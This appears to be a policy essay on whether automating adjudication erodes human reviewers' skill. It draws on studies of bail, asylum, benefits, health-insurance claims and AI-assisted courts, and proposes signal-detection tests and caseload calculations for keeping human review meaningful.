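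Experience doesn't seem to make judges agree with one another. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. The same magistrate reached the same result in two similar cases 76 per cent of the time, while two different magistrates agreed on similar cases only about 55 per cent of the time, close to the rate a coin toss would produce.

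Asylum decisions show the same pattern. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag found that Colombian applicants at the Miami immigration court had a 5 per cent chance of success before one judge and an 88 per cent chance before another. At least one of those judges must have been wrong very often, and neither would have found this out by making such decisions, even over a long career.

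We would expect this from Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trustworthy intuition. One condition is feedback, which bail hearings don't provide, because a magistrate never finds out how the people she kept in jail would have behaved if released. As with hiring, automating such decisions might therefore erode reviewers' skill less than critics fear.

Manchanda and colleagues also found that small formulas, using facts such as a defendant's age, earlier warrants and type of charge, could reproduce between 75 and 100 per cent of a magistrate's decisions. This accuracy is less impressive because the magistrates refused to release people without cash bail in 82.5 per cent of all cases, so a formula that always predicted refusal would have been right that often. The accuracy figures also leave out the decisions that no good formula could explain, which made up 2 to 33 per cent of cases, depending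 on the magistrate.

The decisions that the researchers left out are the most interesting for review. The researchers read the hearing records for a sample of these decisions and could identify a cause for every one. Either someone had entered the data wrongly, the defendant faced charges in another county that the database didn't cover, or the magistrate had responded to a detail that no database field recorded. Much of what the magistrates added to a simple rule came from noticing that the file was wrong or incomplete.

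### What do people add to a risk score?

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. A tool shows them a risk score for each report. For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to display some wrong scores, and the researchers later worked out what the scores should have been. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding some recommendations required a supervisor's approval.

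This study is some of the best evidence that people can catch a machine's mistakes in real casework, because the errors were accidental and nobody was taking part in an experiment. The screeners had information of their own, including what the caller had just told them, and their office had screened calls for years before the tool arrived. The study can't separate the effects of these two advantages. If the screeners caught the errors because they could hear the caller, a newcomer might do nearly as well, but if they relied on a sense of what a serious report sounds like, the office needs people who have taken many calls.

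Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that about 90 per cent of the American bail judges they studied did worse than a risk-scoring algorithm when they overrode its recommendations. Most of these judges' overrides were no better than random choices. The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and they were less inclined to overreact to a striking fact.

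Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of AI in criminal courts, point out that a judge sees things the algorithm doesn't, such as signs of remorse. She can also be swayed by things that should not matter, such as her own tiredness or a defendant's manner. Her judgement improves on the algorithm's score only if she can tell useful clues from distracting ones.

If so, the quality of a right to human review depends heavily on who the reviewers are. Reviewers drawn from the top tenth of judges would justify the right, but the average judge in the study would have made matters worse by intervening. The finding doesn't show whether the best judges learned their skill on ordinary cases or already had it. It also concerns predictions about behaviour, so it may not apply to an officer who checks whether a claimant met the conditions for a benefit.

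Risk scores are a poor test of whether automation erodes judges' skill. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, partly because judges override them so often. Most of the tools are old-fashioned statistical formulas and are not very accurate. One systematic review found that six pretrial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A judge who sees a rough score and often ignores it still has to decide every case herself, so she gets nearly as much practice as before. She would have less reason to think cases through herself if the scores were much more accurate.

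### An office that handed over the work

Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his colleagues studied accountants who had left several routine tasks to their software. By the time the firm withdrew the software, the accountants had forgotten how to do those tasks, but they might still have noticed a wrong figure.

The case study *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023) gives some reason to doubt this. It describes how reliance on an automated system made both the staff and the firm complacent. As a result, people became less aware of what was going on in their work, did less to keep up their competence, and became less careful in assessing the system's output, which is the reviewer's job. One participant said that with automation "you don't really start to contemplate the deep origin of things".

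The researchers also report that this erosion can remain hidden, with neither workers nor managers acknowledging it, much as in Gan and Gan's model.

This single case study describes how a firm lost skill but does not measure how much each person lost. The firm also removed the system entirely, whereas a reviewer usually sees the machine's answer. Still, the study is the closest match to the critics' account among people who do rule-based office work.

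Similar warnings about government offices rest on less evidence. Shorey (2025), in a report for the Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, argues that AI tools for public agencies can erode institutional knowledge and lead to wrongful refusals of benefits when mistakes go unchecked. Her report draws on early deployments in American states and cities, but it does not measure the loss of knowledge.

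Judges also worry about losing their own skills. The Law Gazette reported that judges in focus groups feared they would lose the ability to read and understand source documents if they relied solely on AI summaries. In Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*, a judge in another study calls the potential loss "cognitive atrophy". The judges in that study were also concerned about law students and recent graduates, who traditionally learn by summarising witness testimony and drafting requests for documents, work that AI could take over. Courts will eventually recruit their judges from those graduates. As with the doctors in Natali and colleagues' review, these are expectations, and the actual loss may be larger or smaller.

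### When AI helps and a judge still decides

Most courts that have adopted AI use it to help judges, and the largest trial of this use took place in Pakistan. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. The first group, of 1,197 judges, received JudgeGPT, a chatbot that could search about 128,000 Pakistani judicial opinions, and training in how to use it. Another 180 received the chatbot and a general course on technology and law. The remaining 182 took only the general course.

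Courts where more judges had the chatbot and the training resolved more cases. In a typical district, where about a fifth of the judges had both, the estimated gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3 per cent. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell very slightly. The trained judges' later opinions also compared well with their earlier ones when assessed by another AI model. That model agreed with two experienced lawyers about as often as the lawyers agreed with each other.

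The size of the gain is a little hard to believe. If a fifth of the judges produced all of it, each must have resolved nearly a third more cases than before. Yet the average trained judge logged in only about 60 times in the first 40 weeks and sent roughly five requests a week. The estimate also compares whole districts and has only one year of results after the trial began. The evidence on quality is early too, because it covers only appeals heard within the same courts, and reversals by higher courts may take years.

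The trial doesn't show whether the judges lost any skill, because Mehmood and colleagues measured results while the chatbot was available. The judges, who had averaged 115 cases a month before the trial, still decided cases themselves and mainly used the chatbot to clarify legal concepts and help with drafting, which is very different from the situation the critics describe. The training may have protected some skills, because it steered judges towards improving their own text and away from asking open-ended legal questions.

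The trial could still provide the missing measurement. If the courts withdrew the chatbot from a random selection of judges and gave them the same test files as the control group, the difference in their results would be close to Wang and Baiocchi's skilling effect. The comparison would be imperfect because, by the follow-up survey, 55 per cent of the judges in the control group said they often used generative AI, presumably ordinary chatbots. In a few years it may be impossible to find a control group of judges who have worked without AI.

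A smaller experiment looked at default judgments, in which a court rules for the claimant without a contest because the person being sued didn't respond. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Superior Court in Los Angeles receives up to 30,000 requests a year for such judgments in debt cases. The court's research attorneys spend about four minutes on each request and are supposed to check more than a dozen legal requirements in that time.

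The team first audited 188 debt cases in which the court had granted the request. Of these, 4 per cent had defects that should have prevented judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over. Another 10 per cent should have led to a smaller award, and 32 per cent contained errors that the claimant should have had to correct. The court had rejected none of 92 randomly chosen requests on the grounds the team checked, although six had defects serious enough to rule out judgment. The staff had handled hundreds of ordinary cases like these, so practice alone was evidently not enough for them to catch errors in four minutes.

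The experiment used 66 law students who were new to the task. After 80 minutes of training, each reviewed 12 real cases against a checklist, with up to ten minutes per case. Half saw an AI assistant's recommendation on each requirement, with links to the relevant lines in the documents. The assisted students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and about a quarter faster than those who worked alone. They sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation that an unaided student would have caught, but they corrected most of the AI's mistakes.

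The results for the most serious defects give a better idea of what the unaided students could and couldn't do:

| Cases with defects that should prevent judgment | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Defective cases correctly rejected (of 11) | 73% | 82% |
| Sound cases correctly accepted (of 193) | 82% | 91% |

The students working alone caught eight of the 11 defective cases, but those percentages imply that they also rejected about 35 sound ones. With the AI, they caught nine and wrongly rejected about 17. A newcomer with a checklist and enough time can be suspicious of everything, but has more trouble recognising when an odd-looking file is normal, which people are supposed to learn from ordinary cases. The AI supplied some of that knowledge, but the students would presumably lose the benefit when it was switched off, and nobody tested them afterwards.

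Worledge and colleagues say their students are not a substitute for court staff, who have months of experience and get feedback from judges. Expertise might change how well people use the assistant. The study also had too few defective cases to be confident about the smaller differences. Tracing who had owned the debt required the most reasoning, and both groups caught only three of six defects on that requirement.

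The students' results are some evidence against the critics. With a short course, a checklist and ten minutes per case, they rejected more defective cases than the court had. For work that consists of checking documents against definite rules, time and a good procedure may matter more than years of practice. An agency could provide both without reserving any ordinary cases for humans. But it would have to be willing to pay for those ten minutes. And people who never respond to a lawsuit are unlikely to ask for a review of the result.

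### Schemes in which AI decides first

In the schemes described so far, a person still makes the first-instance decision. Crootof distinguishes this arrangement, in which the AI works like a judge's law clerk, from a tiered one, in which AI decides minor cases and the loser can appeal to a human. Only the tiered arrangement takes ordinary cases away from adjudicators entirely, and it is the one the critics have in mind.

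The most famous example, Estonia's "robot judge" pilot, did not exist. Crootof took her account of it from a March 2019 article in *Wired*, and many other writers have repeated the story. In February 2022 Estonia's Ministry of Justice published a correction saying that it was not developing an AI judge to replace human judges, either for small claims or for court procedure in general, and that there had been no such project.

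In a 2023 lecture Sir Geoffrey Vos, then the most senior civil judge in England and Wales, suggested that machines might take some decisions, at first very minor ones. He said the parties should know which decisions a machine had made and should always be able to appeal to a human judge. That right to human review depends on judges who can still decide minor cases well.

The schemes already in use are more cautious. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a private body that runs dispute hearings outside the courts, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued entirely in writing. The software assesses the claims and drafts a decision, but a human arbitrator has to review the draft before the association issues it. The arbitrator therefore sees every case, but with a decision already drafted. Whether that keeps her in practice depends on how often she works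 out the dispute herself before reading the draft.

German courts have concentrated on automating mass claims, in which thousands of people sue over the same thing. The Higher Regional Court in Stuttgart has used a program called OLGA to group diesel emissions appeals by the points they raise. The local court in Frankfurt has tested another, called Frauke, that helps judges assemble rulings on delayed flights from standard passages. A judge decides each case. These judges probably lose little skill, since they would learn little from their five-hundredth claim about a delayed flight, but a newly appointed judge who has never written such a ruling from scratch might lose more.

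Some Chinese courts use software that finds similar cases and drafts judgments. A judge who has a heavy caseload and receives drafts that are usually right is in much the same position as the accountants were before their firm took their system away.

Tiered decisions are already common outside the courts. Crootof notes that cities use automated systems to issue tickets for minor traffic offences, and companies use them to settle customer complaints. Where a driver can contest a ticket before a person, the arrangement can work because the appeal usually depends on a photograph, a road sign and a short set of rules. The person hearing it may have learned to weigh that evidence in other legal work. Disability claims are different because few people outside the benefits system learn to assess them.

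Crootof also points to a combination of the two arrangements, discussed earlier by Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman, in which an AI makes the first decision and a human with AI assistance hears the appeal. This would be the cheapest way to provide human review, but also the most damaging to the reviewer's skill. She would have no ordinary cases to learn from and would rarely decide even contested ones without AI assistance. An agency considering such a scheme has only until it switches the system on to record how well its officers decide claims unaided.

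## How can nominal review be told from real review?

Nominal review is review that formally takes place but would not catch the errors it is meant to catch. Lost skill is one possible cause. Reviewers can also have too little time, and even a skilled reviewer can miss most errors if she has ten seconds per file. They can also lack the authority to change a decision, lack information, or defer to the machine through automation bias. These four other causes are better documented than lost skill, and an office could have all of them before it automates any cases.

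In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, court rulings, manuals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but together they suggest that reviewers must be able to override the algorithm, must understand how it works, and must weigh all the relevant information themselves.

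Green compared these requirements with research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that people can't reliably do what the policies require. Officials allowed to override an algorithm often make its decisions worse, as most of the bail judges in Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's study did. Explanations of an algorithm's output can lead people to trust it more even when it is wrong. People still rely too much on machines after training and explicit instructions to check them.

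Much of this research, like the bail study, is about predictions, so Green's conclusion is less secure for an officer who checks a claim against definite rules. Green also cites the Allegheny child-welfare screeners as an exception. But his survey is awkward for the critics, because if review often failed while staff still decided plenty of ordinary cases, losing those cases can't be the only reason it fails, and may not be the main one.

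### Too little time, authority or information

The best-known example of hurried review comes from the American health insurer Cigna. In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on a Cigna system called PxDx. The software checks whether the diagnosis on a bill is one for which Cigna accepts the test or treatment. If it isn't, one of the company's doctors signs the refusal. According to internal records, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 payments this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors signed in batches without opening the patient's file.

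At that speed, the 300,000 refusals took about 100 hours of doctors' time. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 70 doctors working full time for the two months. A former executive who helped create the system told ProPublica that reviewing each refusal manually would mean hiring many more doctors.

Cigna disputes this account. It says PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, pays 94 per cent of the claims it checks automatically, and applies only after the patient has had the treatment. It also says the software matches codes without any algorithm or AI, and that its doctors review the mismatches and have no incentive to refuse claims. A patient's doctor can resubmit a claim with a corrected code. Cigna (2023) presented the process as a way to pay doctors faster. However, a ProPublica follow-up lists the four specific objections Cigna sent to the reporters,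 and none of them concerns the review time.

The courts have not settled the dispute. In March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of a class action to proceed, a stage at which claims need only be plausible. He rejected Cigna's view that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", because the health plan required a medical director to make the decision, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). Cigna (2025) then formally denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions in the case broke the law. The parties were still gathering evidence in August 2026, with a trial set for November 2027, according to their *Joint Stipulation* (2026).

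Whatever the court decides, these doctors' skill hardly matters to the result, because even the best doctor could not assess a claim in 1.2 seconds. They were also signing first-instance decisions, which patients could appeal, though Cigna expected only about 5 per cent to do so. Nick van Terheyden, himself a physician, appealed when his insurance would not pay for a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor read the records and overturned the decision. The second doctor's letter refers to the records, so haste may not explain the mistake, but one file is not enough to tell whether the cause was a rigid policy, poor judgement or pressure from the employer.

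Even willing experts struggle when they have too much to check. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops did not measure how many marking errors participants caught, so they are better evidence of how the work feels than of how well people do it.

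Reviewers with enough time may still lack the authority to disagree, as the advisers in Poland's job centres did when managers discouraged overrides. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office said in 2019 that reviewers must be confident they won't be penalised for overriding a system, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* (Clyde, 2021), an opinion article, argues that content moderators also have responsibility without power, because they work at speed, follow strict instructions and see only the posts that the software sends them.

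An employer can also discourage disagreement by making it more work than agreement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of research on AI risks, describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. A form that asks for written reasons only when the reviewer disagrees could have the same effect, even if the employer introduced it to keep good records.

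The British regulator found a similar imbalance in recruitment. *Meaningful human involvement* describes hiring managers who properly assessed the successful candidates but simply clicked to reject those with low automated scores. The regulator treats those rejections as solely automated decisions. The same employer gave applicants real or nominal review depending on their score, so a lack of skill probably doesn't explain the difference.

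A reviewer with both time and authority can still fail if she lacks information. Two former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the claims sent for refusal lacked details as basic as the patient's race and gender. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring an AI as a search for clues, and a reviewer can't find clues that aren't in the file. If the AI went wrong because a database was out of date, a reviewer who consults the same database will probably agree with it, even if she has decided many cases. The Allegheny screeners had another source of information because they heard the caller.

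### How strong is automation bias?

Automation bias is the most studied cause of nominal review. Green cites a study in which London police using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches correct about three times as often as they were. The effect also appears in medical diagnosis with AI. The International AI Safety Report adds that the size and persistence of the bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

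Some people make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with members of the public, and found that both groups rejected correct advice from an AI significantly more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public, but no more willing to follow good advice. The experiment tested whether people follow wrong advice, but not the other half of automation bias, which is whether they miss what a machine fails to flag. The second error is likely to matter more to a reviewer reading a tidy refusal that leaves out one medical report.

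It is also hard to predict who will be biased, and when. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, notes that earlier findings conflict on how time pressure affects bias. An agency therefore can't infer from a published experiment how much its own reviewers defer to the machine.

### Why each cause needs its own remedy

If reviewers are short of time, the agency has to hire more of them or give each one fewer cases. If they lack authority, managers have to stop punishing overrides and make disagreeing as easy as agreeing. If they lack information, they need the whole file and a way to contact the claimant. Practice on ordinary cases would not solve any of these problems, and a week of it would not have helped Cigna's doctors.

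To counter automation bias, reviewers need to make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. Green cites evidence that people work better with an algorithm in this order. But it only helps reviewers who can decide the case themselves. A newcomer who has never assessed a claim will write down a poor first answer and then sensibly replace it with the algorithm's. So an agency that has let its officers' skills fade can't rely on this remedy, even though it is the one that would let the agency keep using the AI.

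Before choosing a remedy, an agency needs to find out why its reviewers are missing errors, and the figure it probably already has doesn't show why. Agencies will be tempted to send reviewers on a course whatever the cause, because a course is cheap and a certificate helps to show compliance with laws that require training and competence.

### What the reversal rate leaves out

The reversal rate is the share of reviewed decisions that reviewers overturn. Green points out that European guidance treats very frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decisions are really automated. The British regulator's 2019 position was more careful because it concerned reviewers who routinely agree and can't show that they assessed the case. A good reviewer checking an excellent system would also be expected to agree almost every time.

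People also interpret high reversal rates too quickly. A US House committee wrote to Cigna that customers in its Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals of advance approval and won about 80 per cent of those appeals, so about 16 per cent of all refusals were reversed. The 80 per cent rate might mean that Cigna refused far too many requests, or that people appealed mainly when they had a strong case. Nobody knows how many of the unappealed refusals were wrong.

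Suppose two reviewers each check 1,000 decisions, of which 100 are wrong. Reviewer A overturns 80 of the wrong decisions and 45 of the 900 right ones. Reviewer B doesn't read the files and overturns one case in eight at random. Both overturn 125 decisions. After A's review, 65 decisions are wrong: the 20 she missed and the 45 she wrongly overturned. After B's, about 200 are wrong, twice as many as before the review.

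A and B differ in sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), which measures how well a reviewer tells wrong decisions from right ones, regardless of how readily she overturns decisions. It uses the hit rate (the share of wrong decisions she overturns) and the false-alarm rate (the share of right decisions she overturns). The function z converts each rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so that 50 per cent becomes 0, higher rates become positive and lower ones negative.

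d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

A's hit rate of 80 per cent converts to a z-score of 0.842, and her false-alarm rate of 5 per cent converts to −1.645, so her d′ is 0.842 + 1.645, or about 2.49. B overturns 12.5 per cent of both the wrong decisions and the right ones, so the two terms cancel and B's d′ is 0.

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains the measure, d′, as the distance between the averages of two bell curves. In this model, each file gives the reviewer an impression of how wrong the decision looks. Her impressions of right decisions form one curve, and her impressions of wrong decisions form another with a higher average. She overturns a decision when her impression passes some threshold, which she can raise or lower without getting any better or worse at reading files.

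Because the reversal rate mixes sensitivity, threshold and the quality of the original decisions, a change in it has several possible explanations. Suppose that the next year reviewer A overturns only 65 decisions in 1,000:

| What changed | Wrong decisions overturned | Right decisions overturned | Total overturned | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the first year) | 80 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 125 | 2.49 |
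| The AI improved | 16 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 65 | 2.49 |
| The reviewer became more cautious | 56 of 100 | 9 of 900 | 65 | 2.48 |
| The reviewer lost skill | 20 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 65 | 0.80 |

A manager who sees only the totals could conclude that the software worked well in all three cases, even though in the last one the number of claimants left with a wrong refusal rose from 20 to 80.

Overall accuracy can mislead in the same way. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that two designs of AI assistant can lead to the same accuracy but shift people's decision thresholds differently, so that they make different kinds of error. Expertise did not protect people from this. A reviewer whose AI assistant makes her less willing to overturn refusals may be as accurate as before but leave more wrongful refusals in place.

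### A test that separates the causes

To calculate d′, an agency has to know which decisions were wrong, and in daily work it usually doesn't. Gan and Gan propose testing reviewers on cases they have not seen and that other people have independently settled. Where real errors are too rare, the agency adds seeded cases, which have known answers and are placed in the queue to test or train reviewers. The same reviewers judge comparable sets of cases with and without the AI's output. The agency counts false alarms as well as missed errors, because a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise seem perfect.

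A benefits office that reviews refused claims might use test files that are half wrongful refusals and half correct ones. In the assisted condition the reviewer sees the AI's refusal and its reasons. In the unaided condition she sees only the file and decides whether to grant the claim. The office should mix in some claims that the AI granted, or she will guess that every file was a refusal. Granting a wrongly refused claim counts as a hit, and granting a rightly refused one as a false alarm.

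If she does well unaided and badly with the AI's output, she has the skill but defers to the machine. If she does badly in both conditions, the cause could be lost skill, but also haste or a thin file. Gan and Gan vary only the AI's output, but an agency could change the other working conditions in the same way:

| What the agency changes for the test | Likely cause if reviewers then do much better |
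|---|---|
| Hides the AI's decision and reasons | Automation bias |
| Lets reviewers take as long as they like | Too little time |
| Supplies the complete file, including the claimant's own evidence | Missing information |
| Removes approval steps and penalties for overriding | Too little authority |
| Makes all four changes, and reviewers still do badly | Lack of skill |

The agency needs the last row because the causes overlap. A reviewer with ten seconds and half a file may do no better with only more time or only the full file, but much better with both. Authority is the hardest condition to test, because reviewers in an exercise know that no manager will object. To measure it, the agency could compare their answers in the exercise with how they handle similar seeded cases in the live queue, and withdraw those cases before any letter goes out.

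Some reviewers also have a second AI tool that scores how doubtful each decision looks. In Gan and Gan's model, if people and the tool contribute independent evidence and people use all of it, the squares of their d′ values add up to the square of the combined d′. In their illustration, reviewers alone have a d′ of about 1.65 and the tool alone 2.5. Together they should reach 2.99 and catch 91 per cent of errors at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. The tool alone would catch about 80 per cent at the same rate. If the reviewers using it also caught 80 per cent, their own knowledge would be adding nothing. The shortfall might be due to deference, or to people and the tool relying on the same clues, and it is hard to tell which from this test.

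The agency must also test reviewers before introducing the AI and at intervals afterwards, and record how many cases each person actually decides, to distinguish skill decay from a skill the reviewer never had. Gan and Gan also suggest introducing the tool to different teams in a random order, so that teams still waiting for it can serve as the comparison group that the Polish colonoscopy study lacked.

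Guidance from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, lists a similar test, "mystery shopping", among the options for employers. The employer supplies deliberately misleading information to check that the reviewer's contribution is meaningful. This could expose a reviewer who approves everything, but it would not measure d′ without a matching set of sound cases.

### How many cases, and who knows the right answer?

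A test has to be long to be useful. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 wrong decisions and 100 right ones measures d′ with a standard error of about 0.25, so reviewer A's true score could plausibly lie between 2.0 and 3.0. The test is easily precise enough to distinguish her from reviewer B, but it is poor at detecting gradual decline. If she took it twice, her score would have to fall by about 0.7 before the change could be clearly distinguished from chance. At the same false-alarm rate, she would then be catching about 56 wrong decisions in 100 instead of 80.

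At ten minutes a case, a reviewer would need 33 hours to get through 200 test cases, and twice that to do the test both with and without the AI. If she hears one contested case a month, she would need more than 16 years to reach 200 in her ordinary work. Using 400 right decisions instead of 100 reduces the error to 0.16 but takes even more hours. An agency can instead give many reviewers a shorter test and combine their results, which would show whether the group is getting worse but not which reviewers are.

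Seeded cases measure only how well people detect the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper about software security, Ghanem (2026) proposes checking for this by comparing how often a checker misses the machine's own errors with how often the checker misses independently planted ones. If the first rate is higher, the checker shares some of the machine's blind spots, and planted errors alone would make the checker look too good. A benefits office could reduce the problem by building its tests from actual AI mistakes, although it could use only the mistakes that somebody caught.

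The harder limit is that much adjudication has no agreed right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, points out that to prove a machine unduly swayed a reviewer, one has to know what she should have decided without it. For many oversight tasks, nobody knows this. For example, the supplier of an AI recruitment tool might state the selection rates it considers fair, but it is unclear whether the employer's reviewer must accept that standard. The paper concludes that for now a court would have to rely on expert testimony.

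The usual solution is to ask several experienced adjudicators to decide each case separately and keep only the cases on which they agree. They will agree on nearly every case about whether a claimant's income was over the threshold. For asylum, where judges can differ as widely as the two in Miami did, a panel might have to throw out most of the cases that matter. The remaining test would be fair but easy, and a reviewer could pass it while doing no better than chance on disputed claims. Agreement is also weaker evidence if the panel members all learned the same mistake from the same training manual.

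The panel's members must still know the work. An agency that waits ten years to assemble its test cases may find that only the reviewers it wants to test are available to decide them. It can avoid this by having its officers decide and store several thousand cases before it automates, but it will have to update the answers whenever the law changes, and the people who do that will need to be in practice.

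## How many cases must people still decide to keep enough reviewers?

An agency can keep testing its reviewers only if it keeps training new ones, and if the critics are right, that requires people to keep deciding ordinary cases. The critics do not say how many. The right to human review would leave little room for automation if people had to decide half of all claims, but few agencies could complain about the cost if one claim in a thousand were enough.

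Nobody has measured the quantities needed to answer this question, so the calculations in the next three parts use hypothetical numbers and do not describe any real agency. They help show which quantities matter most.

### How much can AI decide before the pool shrinks?

Suppose an agency receives N cases a year. Its AI decides a fraction a of them, and people decide the rest without the AI. Claimants ask for a review of a fraction r of the AI's decisions. One reviewer can handle c reviews a year and must decide m routine cases a year to stay in practice.

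The AI makes aN decisions, which lead to raN reviews, so the agency needs raN/c reviewers. Together those reviewers need raNm/c routine cases. People decide only (1 − a)N cases, so the pool can sustain itself only if (1 − a)N is at least raNm/c. Dividing both sides by aN gives:

(1 − a)/a ≥ rm/c

The left side is the number of cases people decide for each case the AI decides. Suppose 1 per cent of the AI's decisions are reviewed (r), and each reviewer does 250 reviews (c) and 500 routine cases (m) a year, which is one review and two routine cases a day over 250 working days. Then rm/c is 0.02, so people must decide at least two cases for every 100 the AI decides, and the AI's share can be at most 1/1.02, or about 98 per cent.

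The value of r depends on how often the AI decides against people and how often those people object. If it refuses one claim in five, and one refused claimant in 20 asks for a review, r is 1 per cent. One in 20 is roughly the rate at which Cigna expected its patients to appeal. A low rate doesn't mean claimants are content. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that people may not know the procedure or may fear that using it will count against them.

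If the agency explains the procedure better and one refused claimant in four asks for a review, r rises to 5 per cent and rm/c to 0.1. The AI can then decide at most about 91 per cent of cases, so people must decide about nine in every 100 instead of two. The more claimants ask for a review, the more routine cases people must decide. An agency that wants to automate as much as possible therefore has a reason to prefer an appeals process that few people find.

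Academic publishing largely escapes this problem because the people who review papers also write them. Li Gan's *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) tracks the records of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. The number of papers ICLR reviewed rose from 1,565 in 2019 to 19,474 in 2026, but each paper has received about four reviews since 2021. From 2025 the conference required every submission to have an author registered as a reviewer, so each new paper brought a potential reviewer, whereas a claim decided by AI does not bring in a new caseworker.

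Even at ICLR, experienced people were harder to find. Gan and Gan report that submissions rose by 59.8 per cent between 2024 and 2025, while the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help decide which papers to accept, rose by 31.9 per cent.

The value of m is the least certain. The colonoscopy research gives a rough number of cases for learning a skill, but not for keeping it. If an experienced reviewer stayed sharp on 100 routine cases a year, people would have to decide only 0.4 per cent of cases when r is 1 per cent. If she needed 2,000, the share would be 7.4 per cent, or 28.6 per cent when r is 5 per cent. To address the critics' worry, an agency could therefore have to leave people anywhere from almost none to more than a quarter of its cases, depending on a number that nobody has tried to find for adjudicators.

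The condition doesn't depend on the size of the caseload, but an agency can't employ a fraction of a person. An agency with 10,000 cases a year and r at 1 per cent would have about 100 reviews, less than half of one reviewer's annual work. It might still want three reviewers, to cover absences and to let a colleague look at a disputed review. Those three would need 1,500 routine cases, or 15 per cent of the total. A large agency that handles many unrelated kinds of claim faces much the same problem as several small ones. Small agencies could share reviewers if their rules are similar enough for practice on one agency's cases to help with another's.

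### How many cases does training take?

Reviewers also retire and change jobs, so an agency has to train replacements. An agency with one million cases a year, where r is 1 per cent and the AI decides as much as the condition allows, has about 9,800 reviews a year. It needs about 40 reviewers, who decide 20,000 routine cases a year for practice. If 8 per cent of reviewers leave each year, the agency has to replace about three (40 × 0.08 = 3.2). If each trainee has to decide 2,000 cases under supervision before she can review, training takes another 6,400 cases a year. Practice and training together take 26,400 cases, about 2.6 per cent of the total.

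This works out to 660 routine cases a year for each reviewer, 500 for her own practice and 160 towards training her eventual replacement. The second figure depends heavily on turnover. If one reviewer in five left each year, perhaps because the job had come to look like a dead end, the agency would have to train eight people on 16,000 cases, and the share of cases that people decide would rise to about 3.6 per cent.

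An agency under pressure would probably cut the training cases first, because for a while it could fill vacancies with caseworkers who learned the job before automation. If a million cases once kept 500 caseworkers busy, the agency could draw three replacements a year from that group for a long time. But they would be further out of practice each year, and the agency would see no sign of trouble until it began to run out of them.

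### What if reviewing counts as practice?

The calculation so far assumes that reviews do nothing to keep a reviewer in practice. That is probably too strict, since a reviewer who works out her own answer before looking at the AI's is deciding a case. Suppose each review is worth a fraction w of a routine case as practice. A reviewer who handles c reviews a year then needs only m − wc routine cases a year. The table shows the share of all cases that people would have to decide, with the other numbers unchanged.

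| What counts | Routine cases per reviewer per year | Human share if r is 1% | Human share if r is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice only, reviews count for nothing | 500 | 2.0% | 9.1% |
| Practice and training, reviews count for nothing | 660 | 2.6% | 11.7% |
| Practice and training, a review is worth half a routine case | 535 | 2.1% | 9.7% |
| Practice and training, a review is worth a full routine case | 410 | 1.6% | 7.6% |
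| Training only, reviews supply all the practice | 160 | 0.6% | 3.1% |

Counting reviews as practice reduces the burden but doesn't remove it, because newcomers still need ordinary claims to learn from.

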